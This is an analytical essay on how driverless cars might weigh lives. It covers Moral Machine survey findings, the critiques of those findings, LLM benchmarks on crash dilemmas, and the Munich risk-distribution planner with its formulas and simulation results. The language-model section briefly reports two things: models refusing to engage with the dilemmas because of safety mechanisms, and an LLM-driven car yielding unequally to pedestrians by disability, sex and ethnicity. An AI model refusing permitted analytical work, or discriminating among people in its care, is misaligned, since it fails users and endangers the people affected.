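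Users answered thirteen scenarios per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six factors, which were sex, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. In every scenario, the software also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to save a given group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The study's nine factors allow about 26 million different scenarios.

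To measure how much a factor mattered, the researchers compared how often characters survived with and without it, averaging over everything else. For age:

effect of age = share of young characters spared − share of elderly characters spared

The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. One of the two groups always survives, so users spared the young in roughly three out of four choices between them. The other very strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Users cared much less about whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, or whether the car had to swerve. They also tended to spare women over men, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. This last preference makes Keeling's imaginary public, which wants cars to spare the rich, less far-fetched than it sounds.

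The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. Respondents in the three clusters differed mainly in how much weight they gave to particular factors. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and those in countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving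 of jaywalkers.

The large sample makes these estimates precise but not representative, because the users chose to take part. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this, and described their users as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would adopt driverless cars early. They also acknowledged that the scenarios left out uncertainty, such as whether the figure ahead is a child and whether the crash would kill the child.

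### Adding the option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine offers no option for a car to ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this omission was why people appeared to favour unequal treatment. They randomly assigned about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain to two groups. The first group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. The second group could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

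Bigman and Gray ran a second study to test whether people liked the third option only because it did not mention killing. This time the option described a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people at risk differed in sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) or status (84.7 per cent). But when they differed in obedience to the law, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare the law-abiding. In a third study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considers only factors such as the number of lives to one that also considers who the people are.

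Awad and colleagues (2020) replied in the same issue of *Nature* that the wording still partly explained the results. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds attractive, but the same car could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They noted that on half of the questions, support for equality had fallen by at least 16 percentage points when the wording was less rosy. They also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their thirteen choices, users could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the settings still clearly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equality. For social status, this contradicted the users' own choices in the scenarios, and the researchers accepted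 that those choices had probably revealed a bias that the users would not want a car to act on.

The slider evidence is weaker than it looks because each slider started at a rough estimate of what the user's earlier choices implied, rather than at a neutral point. More than 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, so they were not simply clicking through, but the starting positions may still have pulled their final settings towards the original result.

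The two teams' results on sex are compatible. Someone may think a car should ignore sex and still save the woman if forced to choose. A slight preference that nearly everyone shares will produce a lopsided vote, and the Moral Machine, which tested sex alongside eight other factors, found only a weak preference for women. The results conflict on age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while the Moral Machine's users favoured the young on every measure the study used.

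### From what people prefer to what cars should do

Even if the surveys agreed, a majority preference would not by itself show what cars should do. Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Yet Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also worked with Noothigattu and others on a system that would learn people's preferences from the Moral Machine's data and settle new dilemmas by something like a vote.

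The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using survey answers to score software's ethics in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*. Engineers commonly judge software by a *benchmark*, a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. This works for recognising pictures because a picture of an apple has a correct label. When the test cases are crash dilemmas and the score is closeness to the average survey answer, a high score means only that the software agrees with the people surveyed. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat that score as a measure of ethics, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer. They vary a case until people's reactions change, then look for the feature that explains the change, as Foot did with the tram driver and the judge. LaCroix also cites Hubert Etienne's complaint that the voting system relies on social acceptability rather than fairness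 or rightness.

The claim that the Moral Machine's scenarios have no right answer is a little too strong. A car that must hit either a child or a cat doesn't face a dilemma in LaCroix's sense, and software that saved the cat would have failed a good test. But tests of this kind catch only gross errors. They can't settle disagreements about age, where a benchmark would be most useful. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established the correct moral theory, which they haven't.

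*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that if there are no objective moral facts, a benchmark has nothing to measure against. LaCroix grants that public acceptability is then the best standard available, and objects only that researchers often present findings about opinion as findings about ethics.

A designer who wanted to follow the public would also have to choose between its views on what is moral, what should be compulsory and what is worth paying for, because a majority vote on each would give a different policy. The people in the 2015 surveys mostly thought that the car should sacrifice its passenger, but did not want a law requiring this and did not want to buy the car.

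A more modest use of surveys is to anticipate how the public will react to a law. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) starts from the premise that people's moral intuitions, including their reactions on hearing about a crash, might affect whether they approve of a law. It does not assume that opinion polls should supply principles for lawmakers or engineers. Awad and colleagues apply the same idea to Germany, where an official ethics commission proposed in 2017 to forbid any distinction by age. They say that a government with such a rule will have to explain it and should expect a backlash when a car kills children to save adults, but they do not say that the commission was wrong.

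This seems the right way to use the results, since even a good rule may never take effect if people will not tolerate it. But a forecast of public anger is only as reliable as the survey behind it. If four in five people really want cars to ignore age, as Bigman and Gray's figures suggest, the German rule should be fairly easy to defend.

### Whether the project puts buyers off

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, think that the Moral Machine has done harm by creating the conflict its designers set out to study. They think people do not really believe that morality always requires the fewest deaths, and only seem to believe it because of the cases they have seen. Most people think that it is wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and that a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers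 onto the parent's own four children. Furey and Hill also adapt Lin's helmet case to seat belts and object, as he did, to hitting the person who took the precaution.

If these reactions are sound, a car that gives special weight to its own passengers could be moral and still attract buyers. Furey and Hill argue that the website hides this possibility, and so persuades people that they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their family. Buyers then hesitate, they argue, and people die in ordinary crashes that driverless cars would have prevented. They also respond to the defence that the website was only meant to start a conversation. They say its creators used data from 1.3 million visitors to build the voting system, which the creators described as able to make "credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

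Furey and Hill are less convincing when they blame the project for the public's reluctance to buy. They give no figures to show that using the website made people less willing to buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues had found the same reluctance before the website existed. It is also unclear whether imagining family in the car removes the conflict, since people who imagined a relative there still rated the sacrifice as moral on the whole and still did not want to buy the car. Furey and Hill's criticism of the website's pictures is more convincing. When one of the two asked relatives to try the website, some took a figure with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient, and they chose differently as a result.

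### Judgements about ordinary driving

Veljko Dubljević's group at North Carolina State University wants to replace the crashes in these surveys with everyday situations. The group thinks a choice between killing an old woman and killing a baby feels too much like a video game for people to respond as they would in real life. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) also object that trolley cases leave out the character of the person acting. They prefer the *agent-deed-consequence model*, which holds that people judge conduct by who acted and why, what they did, and what resulted.

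NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023) describes seven scenarios the group designed for virtual reality. In one, a parent is late taking a child to school and approaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either brakes or drives on, and either arrives on time or has an accident. Every scenario has eight versions because each of its three components can be good or bad. Each participant rates the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

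*Morality on the road* (2025) contains the group's first results for traffic, from written stories rather than virtual reality. The researchers analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read a version of the school story and a version of another, in which a man drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. The cat story explained so little of the variation in the ratings that the researchers set it aside when they checked their results. In the school story, the average ratings were as follows:

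| | Brakes at the yellow light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive parent | 4.7 | 2.9 |

Braking added about 2.5 points on average, and being a caring parent added about 2.4. A caring parent who sped up scored no better than an abusive one who braked. The pattern did not detectably differ among philosophers who leaned towards judging by duties, consequences or character. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that people could agree on rules for cars.

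These ratings seem hard for an engineer to use. Nearly half of the difference between the best and worst scores came from the driver's character, such as whether the driver was a caring or abusive parent, and a driverless car has no such character. The stories also reported the outcome, but a car's planning software has to choose based on risks alone. The researchers acknowledge both problems. The importance people attach to obeying traffic rules does apply to driverless cars, though engineers presumably knew about that already.

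### Language models on the same cases

Since 2023 researchers have also put the Moral Machine's scenarios to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The method is to calculate the same nine effects from a model's answers and combine the differences from the human results into one number:

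distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)²)

A distance of zero would mean that the model gave every factor the same weight as the website's users did on average. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found distances of 0.7 to 0.8 for large versions of Llama and 1.2 to 1.5 for small ones. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that a model ten times larger was, on average, about 21 per cent closer to the human results. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. But *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that most did not agree strongly with human preferences, though they did about as well in languages with little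 written material as in widely used ones.

Takemoto treats a shorter distance as a sign of better moral judgement, and LaCroix's objection to this is hard to answer. A model that matched the public on eight factors but ignored age, as the German commission wanted, would have a distance of 0.49. It would score worse than a model that also favoured the young exactly as much as the website's users did.

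Tests of language models also force a choice, as the surveys do. A prompt in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a car that must kill either a large woman, a female executive, a female doctor and a girl, or their four male counterparts. The model must answer only "Case 1" or "Case 2", so its answer can't show whether it would disregard the victims' sex if the prompt allowed it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in early trials, models often refused to engage with the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms.

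Testing how cars yield to pedestrians is more useful than testing crash choices, because cars meet pedestrians at crossings far more often than they face a dilemma like Marcus's school bus. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examined how often language models in control of a car stop for different pedestrians in otherwise identical situations. Llama 3.1 usually stopped, but less often for a pedestrian described as paralysed. Qwen 3 stopped for paralysed pedestrians only 10 per cent of the time, and it also treated people differently by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, skin tone and social class. A car's cameras could not detect some of the traits described, such as ADHD, so these rates may not carry over directly to the road, though a wheelchair is easy to see.

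## Writing ethical rules into a car's planning software

An engineer who has settled on a principle, from a survey or from argument, still has to turn it into numbers that a planner can compare. Researchers have tried this with many kinds of machine. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such attempts. Some designs are top-down, with an ethical theory written into the software, and others are bottom-up, with software that learns from data.

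One of the most detailed top-down designs for a car comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year, builds five principles for distributing risk into a single planner. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds a survey, further tests and a frank account of the design's faults.

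### From candidate paths to a choice

The planner first generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds. A path includes speed as well as position, so braking gently and braking hard in the same lane are different paths.

For each path, the planner estimates the probability of hitting each nearby road user. A neural network uses a map of the road and up to two seconds of a cyclist's past movements to predict where the cyclist will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a bell-shaped spread of probability centered on the most likely position. The probability of a collision at any moment is roughly the share of that spread inside the space the car would occupy.

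The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. It first works out how abruptly the collision would change the velocity of road user A when A and B collide:

Δv of A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. If a car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian of 75 kilograms who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns this change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

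H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The score is the probability of an injury rated serious or worse on a scale that crash researchers commonly use.

This step already involves several ethical choices. The formula ignores age, sex and damage to property. It also ignores helmets, so Lin's two motorcyclists would get the same score. The crash records made a collision on the driver's side look worse than one on the passenger's side, only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger made the two sides equal so that the planner would not give front-seat passengers less weight.

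Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their scale still implies a partial answer. Once a serious injury is almost certain, a faster crash barely raises the score, even if it makes death much more likely. The planner therefore gives nearly the same score to a crash that badly injures a pedestrian and one that almost certainly kills them.

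Multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm score gives a person's risk at each moment. The planner keeps the highest value over the two seconds, since adding the moments together would count the same possible collision many times. It then scores each path with a cost function:

total cost = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

The comfort penalty rises with harsh acceleration, and the mobility penalty rises as the car departs from its target speed. The planner picks the path with the lowest total penalty, the car follows it for a tenth of a second, and then the planner starts again.

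### Hard constraints and weighted costs

Engineers can add a rule to this procedure in two ways. A *hard constraint* removes a path before the planner scores it. For example, the rule "never drive onto the pavement" removes every path that touches it, however many people that path would save. A *weighted cost* only adds a penalty to the path's score, so the car may still mount the pavement if every other path scores worse.

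A constraint can stop a car from driving at all, even though it seems the natural way to write a strict duty, such as Foot's duty not to injure people. Predictions nearly always leave some chance of a collision, so a car that obeyed "never risk injuring anyone" would not move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Constraints can also conflict. In Nyholm and Smids's case of the oncoming truck, "never endanger a pedestrian" and "never stay in the path of a truck" might together rule out every path, and the engineers would need a further rule.

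Weighted costs always produce an answer, but a large enough cost of one kind can outweigh any other. Geisslinger simulated a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The cost assigned to lost speed gave overtaking the lower total, so the car pulled out.

The ceiling on acceptable risk in the Munich planner is a compromise between the two methods. The planner may choose a path above the ceiling only if no path stays below it. With a ceiling of 0.0000001, the car stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking. If every path exceeds the ceiling, the planner drops comfort and mobility from the formula and compares the paths on risk alone. The ceiling mostly affects ordinary driving, because in a real crash dilemma every path is likely to exceed it.

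*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) mentions another arrangement, in which the planner ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to the highest-ranked before considering anyone else. If pedestrians rank first, even the smallest reduction in a pedestrian's risk justifies any increase in a passenger's. Few people would accept that, even if they think pedestrians deserve special protection.

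### The five principles as formulas

In the formulas below, Rᵢ is the risk to person i on a given path, Hᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of people.

*Least total risk*, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle, uses the average:

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

*Equality* uses the average difference between two people's risks:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

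*Protection of the worst off* uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is:

J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ

Because this figure leaves out probability, it would be far larger than the others without the exponent γ, which is at least 1 and shrinks it. Geisslinger and colleagues take the idea behind the figure from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible.

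*Responsibility* gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger. Each person has a figure rᵢ, from 0 up to but not including 1, for their share of responsibility:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

If a collision could happen only because another person broke a traffic rule, the planner assigns responsibility to that person. A driver who might run into the car from behind also gets a share. Anyone in a motor vehicle gets a small share regardless of conduct, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. The researchers also hope to discourage pedestrians who know that driverless cars will stop from stepping in front of them.

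In the dissertation's version, the planner combines these four figures as follows:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first and last terms add up to w_B / n times the sum of (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ, so the more responsibility a person bears, the less their risk counts. Because rᵢ is always less than 1, the weight on that risk never falls to zero. Without that limit, the formula could have rewarded the car for endangering a jaywalker.

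The *ceiling on acceptable risk* is the fifth principle, and it applies before any of these costs:

choose only among paths with R ≤ R_max, if there are any

Geisslinger defends the combination with simple cases in which one principle alone gives a bad answer. In one case, two people will both certainly suffer the greatest possible harm on the first path, while on the second, one has a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury and the other is safe. A car following only the equality principle would take the first path because both people face the same risk. In another case, the first path gives one person an even chance of the greatest possible harm and leaves the other unharmed, while the second gives each person an even chance of an injury scored at 0.6. A car that only minimised total risk would take the first path. These cases are good reasons not to rely on one principle, but they do not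 show how much weight each should have.

### A worked example

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger finds a pedestrian in its lane, with a cyclist on one side and a barrier on the other. The planner has three paths left, with these invented risks:

| Path | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Brake and drift towards the cyclist | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
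| Steer into the barrier | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Minimising total risk means choosing the barrier, where the total is 0.17. Minimising the highest individual risk means drifting, where nobody's risk exceeds 0.10, and an equality rule leads to the same choice. Protecting only the passenger means braking in lane. These rules all sound defensible, but they lead to three different manoeuvres from the same risk estimates.

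Small changes in the weights matter too. Suppose the company counts the passenger's risk 1.15 times:

- braking in lane: 1.15 × 0.01 + 0.18 + 0.00 = 0.1915
- steering into the barrier: 1.15 × 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.1925

The rule of least total risk now selects braking in lane, which moves most of the danger from the passenger to the pedestrian. The choice changes at a weight of about 1.14. A company could therefore put its customers first, as von Hugo said Mercedes would, with a weight that no outsider would notice. A weight this small is enough only because the two risk totals are close.

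Accounting for responsibility can have the same effect. If the pedestrian crossed against the signal and the planner discounts the pedestrian's risk by 12 per cent, braking in lane again has a slightly lower total than the barrier. A ceiling of 0.12 on any one person's risk would rule out every path except drifting. But the ceilings that Geisslinger tested were 0.001 or lower, so all three paths would exceed them and the planner would choose the one with the lowest total.

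The worst-off rule in this example uses risk, whereas the Munich formula uses harm alone. Suppose the pedestrian's risk of 0.18 from braking in lane is a 30 per cent chance of harm scored at 0.6. The other two paths are much less likely to hit the pedestrian, but the car would be going faster if it did, so the harm is 0.7 if it drifts and 0.8 if it steers for the barrier. If nobody else could suffer worse harm, the Munich version will select braking in lane, the path with the highest risk to the pedestrian.

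### What the simulations found

To choose the weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions. Each question offered two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. The average weights were 0.53 for minimizing total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for protecting the worst off.

These percentages are a poor guide to how much each principle affects the result. In the worked example, with the worst-off rule applied to risk, the survey's weights give costs of 0.111 for braking in lane, 0.078 for drifting and 0.094 for the barrier. The car would drift, although drifting has the highest total risk and the principle of least total risk has more than half the weight. This happens because the formula divides the total risk by the number of people but does not divide the highest risk.

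Geisslinger ran six versions of the planner through the same 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The table adds up the harm scores from all the crashes that occurred:

| What the planner minimised | Car's occupants | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk ("selfish") | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
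| Three principles with survey weights ("ethical") | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused 56 per cent less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, but about 6 per cent more harm to the car's occupants. Total harm was only 2 per cent lower. The researchers wanted this result because they aimed to distribute risk more fairly and had expected carmakers to have an incentive to favour passengers.

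The case for combining principles is weaker. Minimising total risk alone did better than the combination for both occupants and other road users as a whole. The combination did better only for pedestrians and cyclists, by 0.08, which is less than the harm of one serious crash. Used alone, the rule meant to protect the worst off caused almost as much harm as ignoring risk altogether, and more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. The rule ignores probability, so it can make a car accept a high chance of a terrible injury to avoid a remote chance of a slightly worse one, which probably explains some of this result.

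The ceiling made more difference than the choice between ethical and selfish cost functions. When Geisslinger added a ceiling of 0.00001 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter ceiling brought it back up to 12.73. The simulation may explain the rise, because its other vehicles follow fixed scripts and will drive into a car that has slowed or stopped.

Geisslinger could not test the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulations never react. Many of the scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so the figures do not predict crash rates on real roads. In an earlier test with equal weights, Geisslinger and colleagues found that the ethical planner lowered the highest risks to other road users, but those road users suffered about as much harm in simulated crashes as they did with the selfish planner. They attributed the mismatch partly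 to the small number of crashes. The university's own news service (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the software in traffic on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

The principles usually produced similar paths, and Geisslinger reports that a person comparing them in a single scenario could hardly see the difference. But in some scenarios, the car's preferred positions two seconds ahead under two principles were more than 10 metres apart on average. Those scenarios would be useful tests for a regulator because the choice of principle matters in them.

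### Teaching a car with the same costs

Engineers can write a cost function and let software learn how to keep the cost low. Li and Okhrin used three of the Munich principles (least total risk, equality and protection of the worst off) to train a system by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The system learned to choose a target speed and a position in the road, and conventional software then steered the car there.

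The training had two parts. The system earned points for progress, for keeping to a desired speed and for reaching its destination, and lost points for jerky driving and crashes. Separately, it had to keep its accumulated risk cost below a limit:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected total risk cost ≤ limit

This constraint is looser than "never drive onto the pavement" because it applies to an average over whole drives. A very dangerous moment can be within the limit if the rest of the driving is safe enough. The rewards also contain ethical choices. The penalty was 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and 10 points for hitting another vehicle.

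Li and Okhrin trained one version with the ethical cost and another with a selfish cost that counted only the car's own risk. They used 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested the results on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were as follows:

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
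| Ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The researchers conclude that a car which considers other people's safety also protects itself. This is plausible, since a collision usually endangers both parties, but their evidence is mixed. Under the loosest of the three limits, the selfish version faced less risk itself than the ethical version did (0.025 against 0.031). In a simpler system, without the network component that remembers earlier moments, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one under the strictest limit (0.213 against 0.158). The results also varied widely between scenarios. Part of the large gap between the first row and the others may come from the training method, because the system in the first row was trained on rewards alone, with no separate limit on cost.

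Basl and Behrends's two programmers disagree about how much of the training should concern rare crashes, and an experiment by Li and Okhrin bears on their argument. Li and Okhrin made their system revisit rare high-risk moments more often during training. Without this, it failed to keep within the cost limit. All the versions earned similar rewards for ordinary driving, so in this experiment, at least, the extra training on danger did not make ordinary driving noticeably worse.

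The test was easier than real traffic in two ways. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car's perception was reliable. They also calculated risks to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths those people had actually taken, with some random error added, whereas a car on the road has to predict those paths.

### Risk from the other road user's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners like the one from Munich calculate everyone's risk from the car's own point of view. When a driverless car overtakes a slower car through the other driver's blind spot and then cuts in front, its planner estimates a low risk because it has the car's exact planned path. But the other driver has not seen the car coming and may brake or swerve.

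Two people in the same encounter can face different risks because one would suffer more in a collision, or because one knows less about what the other will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. Their criticism is unfair on the first point, since the planner's formulas give a pedestrian and a car's occupant different harm scores for the same crash. They are right on the second, because the planner estimates the uncertainty in the car's predictions about a cyclist but leaves out the cyclist's uncertainty about the car.

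Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair, one from the car's point of view and one from the other road user's. Leaving out a discount for moments further ahead, the costs are:

- egoistic cost = average risk from the car's point of view
- altruistic cost = average risk from the other road users' points of view
- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The researchers compared the three planners in 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk, because it exposed the car to much more risk without consistently reducing the risk to others.

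In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the other two waited. But considering other people did not always make the car more cautious. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they could not.

These percentages describe estimated risk rather than injuries, and they rely on information that no car yet has. Tolksdorf and colleagues acknowledge that models of what other road users expect a driverless car to do are at an early stage. They set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at one of three levels, and gave every driver in a scenario the same level, so the study did not test whether a car could detect which driver had failed to see it. The results are still a good reason to build such a model, because the larger reductions in risk for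 other people came with a fairly small disadvantage to the car.

### Where the method breaks down

All these planners depend on the car recognising people. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, identify errors of perception and classification as the main type of technical failure. Their best-known example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it never produced a workable plan to avoid her.

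In the Munich planner, a mistake of this kind would affect both parts of the risk calculation, the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. The software would predict the wrong sort of movement, and if it mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle, it would also use the harm formula for people protected by a car body. The planner's probabilities include only uncertainty about where road users will go, and are calculated as if it had identified them correctly.

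Accounting for uncertainty about what an object is would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the planner multiplies the pedestrian's risk in the worked example by the probability that the object in the lane is a pedestrian. If that probability falls below about 88 per cent, the option with the least total risk changes from the barrier to braking in lane. The arithmetic is the same as for the jaywalker's 12 per cent discount, although this pedestrian has done nothing wrong. People who are hard for the software to recognise, perhaps because they are crossing at night, would get less protection for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues instead recommend taking precautions whenever a vulnerable person may be present.

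Estimates of severity are also rough, because a car cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting, and it has little information about that vehicle's safety equipment. Geisslinger also found that the planner underestimates the chance of a crash. The predicted spread of positions extends into places where a vehicle could not go, so the probabilities on the road add up to less than 1. In the worked example, a 15 per cent error in the passenger's risk would change the decision in the same way as a 15 per cent bonus for the passenger, and somebody looking at the outcome could not tell which had caused it.

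Responsibility is harder still to estimate. Kauppinen pointed out that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing them, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software cannot make every such distinction. Another driver may swerve to avoid something that the car's sensors cannot see, and the planner would then give less weight to that driver's risk even though the manoeuvre was sensible. Since even a small reduction in weight can change the result, this seems a good reason to leave responsibility out until cars can estimate it better, except for the greater danger that heavy vehicles bring to the road.

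Better sensors would not resolve conflicts between the principles. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to the Munich planner on these grounds in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the critics as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these directly oppose each other in certain situations. Rawls, for example, was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, and it is not obvious that his principle should govern a tenth of a second of steering.

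Principles that conflict can still be usable, since people also have to weigh conflicting principles. But people can weigh them differently from case to case, while the planner needs fixed weights before the car sets out, and there is no agreement on what those should be. In Geisslinger's survey, about four in five respondents gave answers consistent with some set of weights for the three principles, but the weights differed between respondents, especially the weight on protecting the worst off. Geisslinger acknowledges that the respondents were not representative and that an average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that future surveys ask people which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer, but that would not settle who is entitled to set the weights.

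## Cars that learn to drive and have no written rule

People set the weights in a planner like the Munich one, but a learned driving system need not contain any code that mentions pedestrians, passengers or acceptable risk. The London company Wayve sells such a system (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Wayve began carrying robotaxi passengers in September 2026, with safety drivers on board, according to O'Malley's *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (2026).

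### Copying a driver

An end-to-end network does the work of perception, prediction and planning in one piece. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe two main ways of training one. In *imitation learning*, engineers record somebody driving, show the network what the cameras saw at each moment, and compare its output with what the driver did:

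imitation error = average of (network's control − driver's control)²

The training software then adjusts the numbers inside the network, a little at a time, to reduce the error. The formula does not distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone. If the recorded drivers slow down for people at the kerb, the network will probably learn to do so too. The other method is reinforcement learning, which Li and Okhrin used. Hu and colleagues note that networks trained in these ways are opaque and do badly in situations that were rare in their training, as crashes are likely to be.

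Values can therefore first enter through the choice of recordings. *PAD* (2026) estimates how much each recorded drive improves a particular network, and finds that the same collection is more useful to some networks than to others. An engineer who discards a thousand uneventful drives past school gates because they add little to the average score may change how the car passes schools without having considered that effect.

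### Adding traffic rules as a reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) found in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* that imitation alone can go badly wrong. They used a *vision-language-action model*, which joins a model trained on text and pictures to a part that outputs driving controls, so it can both drive and write a reason for what it does. From about 20,000 images recorded in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the model learned to imitate a program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

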